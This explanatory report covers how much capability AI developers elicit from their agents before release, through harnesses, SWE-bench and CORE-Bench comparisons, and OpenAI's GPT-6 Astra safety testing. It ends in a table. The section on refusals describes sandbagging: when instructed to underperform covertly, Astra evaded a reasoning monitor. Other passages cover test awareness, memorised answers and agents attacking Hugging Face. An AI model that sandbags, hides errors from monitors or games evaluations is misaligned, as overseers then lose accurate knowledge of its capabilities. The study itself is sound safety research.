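# Whether AI developers get everything out of their agents before release

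## What elicitation is and how to tell whether any is left

Elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do. People do it by writing better prompts, connecting the model to tools, building software around it, letting it run longer or training it a little more. The model's test scores can change a lot even though the model stays the same or nearly the same.

The companies that train the leading models now ship their own agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also test each model before release, partly to learn whether it could do harm. After release, outsiders start building on the model, and people disagree about how much they can still add. This matters because tests before release cannot reveal an ability that nobody brings out until afterwards.

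### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent combines the model with a program that puts the task, some instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command in a terminal. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the program hits a limit on steps or cost.

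The program around the model is called the harness. Many researchers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and define the harness as everything in an agent except the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the harness's work into six jobs. The harness turns raw material such as logs and web pages into something the model can read, and it selects what enters the context and what to summarise or drop. It runs the loop, including retries and any subtasks given to other copies of the model. It also executes the actions, stores plans, notes and files between steps, and checks the results.

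Django, a Python framework for building websites, had a small bug that let usernames end in a line break. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) compares the records of two agents that worked on it. Both found the two faulty lines and made the same correction. One wrote test scripts that crashed because the settings were missing, fell back on a simpler script, and submitted the fix without running Django's own tests. The other ran the whole suite for that part of the code, and all 494 tests passed. A better model might have run the suite unprompted, but a harness could also have required it, as some do.

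Harnesses vary greatly in size. mini-SWE-agent, a research tool, has about 100 lines of code: a loop, one prompt template, one tool (the command line), a list of past messages and two limits. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system, and subagents that can start their own subagents.

### Post-training, and two views of what remains

Post-training is all the training that follows the first large run. For agents, much of it is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. The developer puts the model into a harness, sets it many tasks, such as fixing bugs with known tests, and adjusts the model to make the behaviour in successful runs more likely. Builders of early harnesses had to spell out good habits in the prompt or enforce them in code, such as making a plan, rerunning the tests after each edit, and reading the error message before trying again. A model that has had enough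 practice does these things without instruction. Guo and colleagues call this internalisation, because planning, tool use, checking and recovery move from the software into the model's parameters.

Practice also fits a model to particular tools. For example, Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report released with the model in late 2025, that it had trained Claude for web search on short snippets of pages rather than full documents.

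One view is that outsiders have little left to find, because the developer owns the model and can run it in its own harness as often as it likes before anyone else has access. On this view, the model already plans and checks its work by release, and it works best with the tools it practised with. A third party can only swap those tools for less familiar ones. The slogan for this is that post-training "ate the harness", and controlled studies disagree on how far it holds. The tiny mini-SWE-agent supports it, with reported results in the same range as systems a thousand times larger. Barbaste and colleagues caution that these figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

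The contrary view is that specialists will keep finding a great deal that developers missed. Developers tune for what most customers do, such as ordinary programming, web research and customer service, and their product has to be cheap, quick and safe as well as capable. In the code that Barbaste and colleagues read, the production harnesses differ from the 100-line one mostly in safety, recovery, cost control and room for extensions, and hardly in their ability to complete tasks. A firm that only hunts for security holes knows its field, can spend far more on a single problem than a general product would, and may work on tasks that look little like the ones in the developer's training.

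Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. One of their main examples is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a hard set of programming tasks. The model scored 45.9% in the plain harness that the benchmark's organisers use for every model, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the plain harness. The example supports the claim that harnesses matter, but Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, so the example is equally good evidence that outsiders will struggle to build a better one than the developer has.

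The same goes for a result in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard research questions, a combination of memory, clearing of old search results, and subagents raised the model's score from 70.48% to 85.30%. Anthropic got this gain of almost 15 points from harness work before release, even though the model was already thoroughly post-trained. The setup included a tool for fetching full documents that had not been part of the model's search training.

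The two views can agree that software around the model still matters. They disagree about how far habits learned in training carry over to new tasks. If a model that learned to debug Python also behaves sensibly in an unfamiliar game or a security audit, specialists will find only small improvements, but if its habits stay close to the training tasks, there will be room for larger ones in every new field.

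### Outside gain, worked on SWE-bench Verified

A comparison needs a number, and the natural one is outside gain: the best score that outsiders reach with a released model, minus the best score that its developer reached with the same model on the same tasks. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H. Then

outside gain of M = (largest B(M, H) over third-party set-ups) − (largest B(M, H) over the developer's set-ups).

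If outsiders get more out of an agent than its developer did, and the comparison is fair, then the developer did not get everything out of it. Even if the developer did better, the agent may have abilities that outsiders have not found yet.

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because many scores have been published for it. The SWE-bench project, which maintains it, describes it as 500 real software problems that human annotators checked for clear descriptions, correct tests and solvability. The agent gets the code and a report of the bug, and its fix counts if the tests pass.

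Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over five trials. Guo and colleagues compared this with the model's scores in two outside harnesses. OpenHands, a large open-source agent platform, reached 77.6%, which is 3.3 points lower, or about 16 of 500 tasks. mini-SWE-agent reached 76.8%, 4.1 points lower. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reported 76.2%, and mini-SWE-agent reached 74.2%. On these figures, the outside gain is negative for both models.

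Guo and colleagues attribute the developers' lead of two to four points to better prompts, choosing among several candidate fixes, and more computing. Choosing among candidates looks doubtful as an explanation, because Google DeepMind labels its figure a single attempt and Anthropic's is an average. mini-SWE-agent is also a weak baseline. Its maintainers write that they do not tune it for higher scores, because they want one plain set-up for comparing models.

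However, the definition refers to the best outsider, and neither OpenHands nor mini-SWE-agent was the best. Johnson and Helm list the official scores of 107 systems, the latest from December 2025. On that list, the software company Sonar scored 79.2% with Opus 4.5, and Live-SWE-agent, a third-party agent that modifies itself while it works on a task, scored 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Developer's score | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Best outsider in the list | Outside gain |
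|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 79.2 (Sonar) | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 74.2 | not given | 77.4 (Live-SWE-agent) | +1.2 |

The gap for Gemini has changed sign, but it is only six tasks out of 500, or 1.2 points, which is too small to rely on. If each task were an independent trial with an 80% chance of success, one run through all 500 would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The true run-to-run noise is probably smaller, since an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, but a gap this size between two published scores could still be chance. Outsiders and developers seem to have been about level on this benchmark by late 2025.

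This was not yet true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, whose scores on Johnson and Helm's list range from 33.6% in June 2024 to 62.8% in February 2025. Part of that spread arose because Anthropic updated the model in October 2024 without changing its name. The updated version scored 49.0% that month in a simple harness with a few tools. Three other harnesses whose entries name the updated version scored 46.2%, 50.8% and 53.0% by early December, a much narrower range. But EPAM, an outside company, entered an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, scoring 39.6% in October, 55.4% in December and 62.8% in February. The labels don't give the model version, but the first entry came a week after the update, so the 23-point rise owes more to EPAM's work, or to heavier spending per task, than to a change of model.

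The benchmark has since lost credibility. OpenAI, which helped create it, said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well because models had seen some of the problems in training and because, in an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The research institute Epoch AI rated it flawed in September 2026. Scores are also close to the maximum. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a now-archived results page from the testing company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Outside gain cannot exceed 100 minus the developer's score, so a new harness could add at most three points for a model with that score.

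### How a measured gain can mislead

The most common problem is that the harnesses being compared spend different amounts of money. Agents read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and a harness that allows more tokens gives the agent more chances to notice a mistake. Guo and colleagues compared harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of command-line tasks. The best one scored 13.5 points higher than a plain one, but it fed the model a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt, against 79,400 for the plain one. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the harness's design. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's 15-point gain on research questions came from design, because the memory and subagent options came with larger token allowances.

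Another way to spend more is to have an agent make several attempts and select one. In Johnson and Helm's list, a small open model, Skywork-SWE-32B, scores 38.0% on its own and 47.0% in an entry marked as the best of eight attempts. A second small model rises from 52.2% to 60.4% in the same way. Developers also use this method. When Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had beaten every human candidate on its hiring test for engineers within the two-hour limit, it explained in a footnote that the system had made several attempts and selected among them. A developer's single-attempt score is therefore not directly comparable to a start-up's best-of-eight score.

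A higher score can also come from tuning on the test. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are public, so a builder can look at the failures, patch the harness and submit again. EPAM's rising scores may reflect general improvements or fixes that help only on those 500 tasks, and the scores alone don't show which. The remedy is to test the finished harness on held-out tasks that its builder could not see. AI developers also tune on tests. For τ²-bench, which tests the model as a customer-service agent, Anthropic added prompt instructions that targeted Claude's known failures under the standard prompt.

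Taking the best of many submissions inflates the measured gain even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten groups each build a harness exactly as good as the developer's, and chance moves each score by about one point. The best of the ten will on average score 1.5 points above the developer. That alone could account for Gemini's +1.2. Outside gain, as defined, is prone to this error because it compares the best of many outside submissions with the score of a single company, which often reports an average.

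Cheating is harder to see from a score. An agent with internet access can look up the answer, and the fixes for SWE-bench problems are in public code repositories. Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, penalises runs that fetch solutions from the web. A model can also remember an answer from training. In one competition problem in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card, the model's working led to the fraction 27903/32768, and the final step was to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the problem and does not follow from its working. Memorised answers raise both the developer's score and the outsider's, which leaves less room for either to improve.

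Sometimes the two scores being compared come from different tasks. Anthropic corrected errors in the airline section of τ²-bench and reported results on both versions. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected one, a difference of almost 18 points that comes entirely from the corrections. Smaller changes are easy to miss when a tool keeps its name. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 has the model issue commands through tool calls, while version 1 extracted them from the model's text.

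Giving an agent more computing resources during a test can also raise its score. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic traced failure rates of up to 13% to tight resource limits, mostly because containers ran out of memory, and doubled the limits for every model it tested. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 56.7%, compared with the 54.2% Google had published using the same harness. By the definition above, the higher limits produced an outside gain of 2.5 points. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard does not allow entrants to change those limits.

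A matched comparison removes most of these faults by changing only the harness and keeping the model, tasks, token budget and number of attempts fixed. Zhang and colleagues recommend either one locked harness for all models or a full grid of models against harnesses. The grid lets them split the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, and the interaction between them, meaning that some harnesses help some models more than others. Post-training a model inside its developer's own harness should make the interaction large, and it does show up in the figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, replacing a coding harness with a general-purpose one lowered the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 34 points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48. A gain that outsiders find with one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another company's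 model.

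## What developers test before release, and what they leave untested

Leading AI developers test each new model for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results in its system card. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI uses such tests to rate a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in any of these areas, OpenAI has to protect it more heavily. A test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can therefore lead to a rating that is too low, and nobody may notice until outsiders get more out of the model.

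### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical in hacking, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test set-ups, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the launch figures, adds some of the scores. The budgets varied widely, as four of the hacking tests show.

| Test | What the agent gets | Budget and attempts | Astra's result |
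|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Source code, the official fix, debugging tools | Five attempts, best progress counts | 100% |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws to turn into attacks | Source code, an input that triggers the flaw, no network | A cap on tokens, none on time | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench: 262 compiled programs to reverse-engineer | The program without its source code | One attempt, or the best of four | 88.0%, or 99.2% |
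| Expert-led search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | Working attacks on both |

The expert-led test gave Astra the most favorable conditions. OpenAI ran it in the standard Codex harness at a very high reasoning setting. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release.

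The card names a harness for only this capability test, and that harness, Codex, is a general coding product. A harness built for finding security holes might do better, and so might a person working with the agent. OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra ideas or steering its research because it wanted to know what the model could do alone. It also notes that in most such work today, a human directs the agent toward promising parts of the program and away from dead ends. So the test leaves out the way a skilled outsider would most likely use the model.

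Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, got less far than OpenAI on the hardest targets. It ran Astra in sandboxes without public internet access, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top class. The two companies used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's run also had web access and dozens of subagents, which may explain part of the difference.

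OpenAI also has stronger set-ups than the ones behind some of its published scores. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 data-science competition problems, OpenAI first built a collection of good solutions with a harness that uses extra computing on each problem. It then ran the model without the harness and scored it by where its solutions ranked in that collection. OpenAI reports how close the model came to the harness's solutions, but not what those solutions scored. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has to improve a small open model by further training, and OpenAI gave it five hours instead of the full benchmark's ten. OpenAI used both tests in judging that Astra was below High in AI research. Extra effort matters most in an area like this, where a better result could still have changed the rating.

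### Refusals and restricted versions

A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold for concern is 80%. Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, and it used the higher figure. The true score is somewhere in between, so it could be above or below the threshold.

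The other remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for the tests that decide whether a model is Critical in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, also had such a version of Astra and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's filters switched off. According to noze, OpenAI also measured its highest hacking scores without the production safeguards.

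Removing a model's refusals can reduce its other abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. Neither version reliably shows the most a model can do, so it makes sense to test both and keep the better score. OpenAI did this for Astra on a protein test, where the ordinary version scored slightly higher.

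Testing without safeguards also complicates the idea of outside gain, because the developer's best score may come from a version that outsiders cannot use. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders. Anthropic splits access similarly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards and is available only to verified organisations. An outsider may therefore score below the developer on a hacking test because the model they can use refuses most of the tasks.

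### The "lower bound" warning

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's scores on hacking challenges were likely lower bounds, because additional scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". It introduced this caution with "as always", so the caution was already routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states, before all its capability tests, that the company tried various elicitation methods but that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability. The GPT-6 Astra card repeats this passage almost word for word.

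OpenAI still gives the warning, but its wording barely changes from one model to the next, so readers can't use it to judge how much any particular score understates a model's abilities.

OpenAI uses the opposite term in its August 2026 notes on updated GPT-5.6 models, where it writes that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". The two statements are compatible if "upper bound" refers only to how long the model may think. Prompts, tools and harness can still improve, so a score can be the highest that a given set-up will yield and still understate what the model can do.

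GPT-5's hacking tests show how much the set-up mattered. OpenAI gave the models five simulated networks to break into, with 30 attempts at each, and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)^12.

An earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, failed all 16 of its attempts at these exercises when it came out. In the larger test it solved one network once in 30 attempts. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and its pass@12 would be about 33%. The first test was too small to reliably detect an ability of that size.

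The full GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of the five networks without hints, while the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice. OpenAI attributed this to the full model's tendency to work for a shorter time. A harness that made the full model keep working might have eliminated the difference, but OpenAI did not report trying one.

Outside testers also worked under tight limits. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) allowed GPT-5 50 turns per challenge. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. XBOW, a security-testing company, soon reported much stronger results with GPT-5 in its own harness. OpenAI also sold a "pro" setting of GPT-5 that ran extra computation in parallel, but did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered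 the ordinary results strong proxies. A year later, OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents and more than a day on one target.

Some errors raise scores instead. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from its training data. It scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39.0% on an updated version containing only flaws published after its training data ended. OpenAI used different scoring methods for the two versions, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

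A test can also fail in ways that are hard to interpret. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, each question offers five candidates, only one of which binds to its target. Astra scored 0.0%, although picking one at random would be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI didn't tell the model how many candidates bind, so it may have chosen several or none. Some earlier versions had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one did.

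The model could also hold back, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they do not show that it holds back on its own. The concern has grown since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and worries that test awareness may have affected the biology scores.

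### What the company frameworks require

OpenAI's policy is the most specific about elicitation. In the version of its Preparedness Framework adopted in April 2025, OpenAI commits to approximating what the attackers in its risk scenarios could get out of the model, by testing with the most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI also warns that the results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

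OpenAI's practice follows much of this. The standard Codex harness may not be the best available scaffold for finding security holes, since specialist companies build harnesses for that purpose.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. Anthropic also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. The company said it seeks to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that its tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it.

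Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first policies both called for new tests at set intervals. Anthropic's, from September 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and another every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the three-month interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements in elicitation, which it counted in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

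These rules reflect the fact that people keep finding more capabilities in a model after its main training is over. They do not specify how much more, or whether developers or outsiders will find it. The rules have since changed. By February 2025 Google DeepMind was promising regular tests without a fixed interval. In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its policy around Risk Reports, which it committed to publishing every three to six months. These reports can take new elicitation methods into account, but the publishing schedule is not a requirement to repeat the tests.

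OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its tests as needed, but sets no deadline.

One possible reason for dropping the fixed intervals is that new models arrive quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a developer's newest model would rarely still be its newest after six months. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't account for older models that remain on sale while the harnesses around them improve.

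### What the EU asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a stricter standard. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers underestimate what the model can do or that the model deceives them. Methods include extra computing at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

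The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the risk scenario under test. Their testing must also match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolding and tools where they know of products that use similar models. This second duty covers third-party harnesses, so a developer that knows customers run its previous model in an outside company's harness can't test the next one only in a bare loop.

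The work required depends on which misusers the developer has in mind, since matching what an amateur with a subscription can get out of a model takes far less work than matching a well-funded criminal group. The Code does not require a developer to equal the best legitimate specialist, so a security start-up that gets more out of a model does not by itself prove a breach. But once the start-up publishes its harness, misusers can copy it, and the developer would have reason to include it in later tests. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This is the Code's closest equivalent to the timed rules that the companies dropped.

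### Why a developer might stop early

Short test windows are well documented for outside testers. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later, received changed versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It also found a fault in the safeguards, as an early version with the outer filters off rarely refused the requests in one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. This work was useful, but it took time that could have gone into elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that limited time restricted its analysis of how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own teams have a model for longer, and it is only an inference that they are similarly rushed.

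The cost of elicitation is harder to judge. The tokens for one attempt can be cheap, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into its simulated company network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 each, or about $2,000 in total. Even so, AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities. The network took AISI five months of skilled work to build, and specialist harnesses need skilled people too, so expert time probably limits elicitation more than computing does, though no developer has published a cost breakdown that would confirm this.

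Developers also restrict some tests because the tests themselves are risky. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations and temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave models internet access. OpenAI tightened its own controls after its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July. One can infer that these measures lower test scores, since an agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download a missing tool, while an attacker's agent can.

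Developers may also leave specialist abilities for later when they release a general product. On 5 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained for security research. The model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This does not show whether OpenAI could have got similar results from Astra with a better harness, because GPT-6 Cyber had further training.

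The thresholds can weaken the incentive too, although this is entirely inference. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's framework, so once Astra had reached it in hacking, a higher score would not have changed its rating. In AI research, where Astra was below High, a stronger harness could only have brought OpenAI more obligations. However, OpenAI did rate GPT-6.2 Astra High in that area in November, which counts against this suspicion.

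### Why it might keep going

Competition gives developers a reason to get high scores from their agents. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking that both companies cite, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. The race is documented, but its effect on elicitation is inferred and could go either way. A company that wants the top score will work on its harness, but rushing to launch before a rival leaves less time for that work.

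Revenue gives developers a reason to focus on elicitation that customers can afford. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Paying customers benefit from both the higher score and the shorter wait. The figures don't prove this, but a company selling such a product seems likely to look harder for gains at ordinary budgets than for what the model could do in a week with a thousand attempts.

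Developers also have reason to help outsiders test their models well, and OpenAI has given the evaluator METR a guide to setting up one of its models. Exame reports that OpenAI said its safety requirements may delay releases, and that it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI was willing to delay that launch for safety work, but making a model safe enough to release is a different task from finding the harness that gets the most out of it.

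## CORE-Bench: the developer's harness beats the academic one

If developers leave a lot untested, outside researchers should sometimes be able to beat them with a harness of their own. In the first such comparison on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but only 42% in a harness that academics had written for the benchmark.

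### The benchmark and its shared harnesses

Each CORE-Bench task starts from the code and data of a real paper in computer science, social science or medicine. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets these files and a README but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install the right libraries, run the code, find the relevant number or figure in the output and answer questions about it. One task asks which study group has the highest median cardiac concentricity, a measure of the heart's shape. Much of the difficulty comes from old code that doesn't work with current versions of its libraries. There are 45 tasks, so each is worth 2.2 points.

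*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) aimed to make results like these comparable by running every model in the same harnesses. Princeton University hosts the leaderboard, which began with nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness.

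The team used two harnesses for CORE-Bench Hard. The benchmark's creators wrote CORE-Agent specifically for it, while the HAL Generalist Agent has general-purpose tools and also runs on other benchmarks.

### Opus 4.5 in Claude Code

Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42.2%) with CORE-Agent and 15 (33.3%) with the general harness. About a week after the team published these results, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, told them that he had got far more out of the model with Claude Code. They spent three days checking his run. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor announced in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model had solved 35 tasks (77.8%).

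CORE-Agent scored 35.6 points below Claude Code, an outside gain of −35.6 points. The Claude Code run was also cheaper. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, lists it at $87, compared with $169 for the same model in CORE-Agent. These costs exclude the discounts providers give for resent text, so they roughly track how much text the model read and wrote. Claude Code therefore did not score higher by using more tokens.

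Kapoor's team then checked the failed answers by hand. The grader accepted a number only if it fell within a range calculated from three earlier runs by the benchmark's creators. Where those runs had all given the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team accepted eight answers and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to 95.5%, with two failures in 44 tasks. (Eight extra passes would make 43 out of 44, so one of the eight may have passed already.)

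The fair comparison is Claude Code's 77.8% against CORE-Agent's 42.2%, because the same automatic grader scored both. The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score, 95.5%, only for the Claude Code run, and CORE-Agent may have lost points to the same grading errors.

### The other Claude models

Claude Code isn't necessarily the better harness for Claude. The leaderboard lists scores for four Claude models in both harnesses, on separate *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages. CORE-Agent has two runs per model, one with a higher reasoning setting, and the table uses the higher score.

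| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference | Best score in the general harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33.3% ($100) | 46.7% ($66) | +13.3 | no run |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) | −8.9 | 35.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44.4% ($92) | 62.2% ($68) | +17.8 | 33.3% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) | +35.6 | 33.3% |

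Claude Code scored higher than CORE-Agent with three of the four Claude models, and CORE-Agent scored higher with Opus 4.1. However, each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Only the gap for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be chance. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 is borderline, and the other two could easily be noise.

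The shared harnesses also gave a misleading picture of Anthropic's progress. In the general harness, the three models released between August and November 2025 scored almost the same. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1, which was three months older, but in Claude Code it solved nearly twice as many tasks as Opus 4.1.

### Kapoor's two explanations

Kapoor was unsure what caused the jump and suggested two possibilities. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Or CORE-Agent's detailed, low-level instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

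If the developer's harness does better because the model was tuned to it, the developer has a lasting advantage, since outsiders usually can't retrain the model to suit their own software. If the academic harness does worse because of its old instructions, any outsider could fix the problem by deleting them.

The most direct test would be to remove the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and run Opus 4.5 again. If the instructions were the problem, the score should rise towards 78%. Another test would be to run a similarly strong model from another company in both harnesses. If the old instructions lower scores, that model should also do worse in CORE-Agent. If the gap comes from tuning to Claude Code, only Claude should benefit from that harness.

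The leaderboard is only weak evidence about why Claude Code did better. Opus 4.5 did even worse in the general harness, which was not specific to CORE-Bench, so removing benchmark-specific instructions is probably not enough. But the general harness may have other weaknesses. Sonnet 4, the oldest of the four models, fits neither explanation well. It came out before the 4.5 series but still scored higher in Claude Code, though that gap may be noise.

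Kapoor thought the result could change the industry. His team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so one harness could work with every model. He argued that if developers train models to fit their own harnesses, companies that build on those models will have to keep rewriting their software and will become less able to compete with the developers. He also called on AI companies to disclose which harness they use for published scores. However, his argument is based on one benchmark, and the evaluator METR found no comparable advantage for Claude Code when it ran Opus 4.5 on its own tasks.

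### Model and harness on the corrected benchmark

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read agents' logs from CORE-Bench Hard to find faults in its tasks. They removed 16 of the 45 tasks, edited another 15 and added ten. They ran three models on the resulting 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. Each model ran in its developer's harness, in CORE-Agent and in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness.

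| Model | Developer's harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% | −7.7 |
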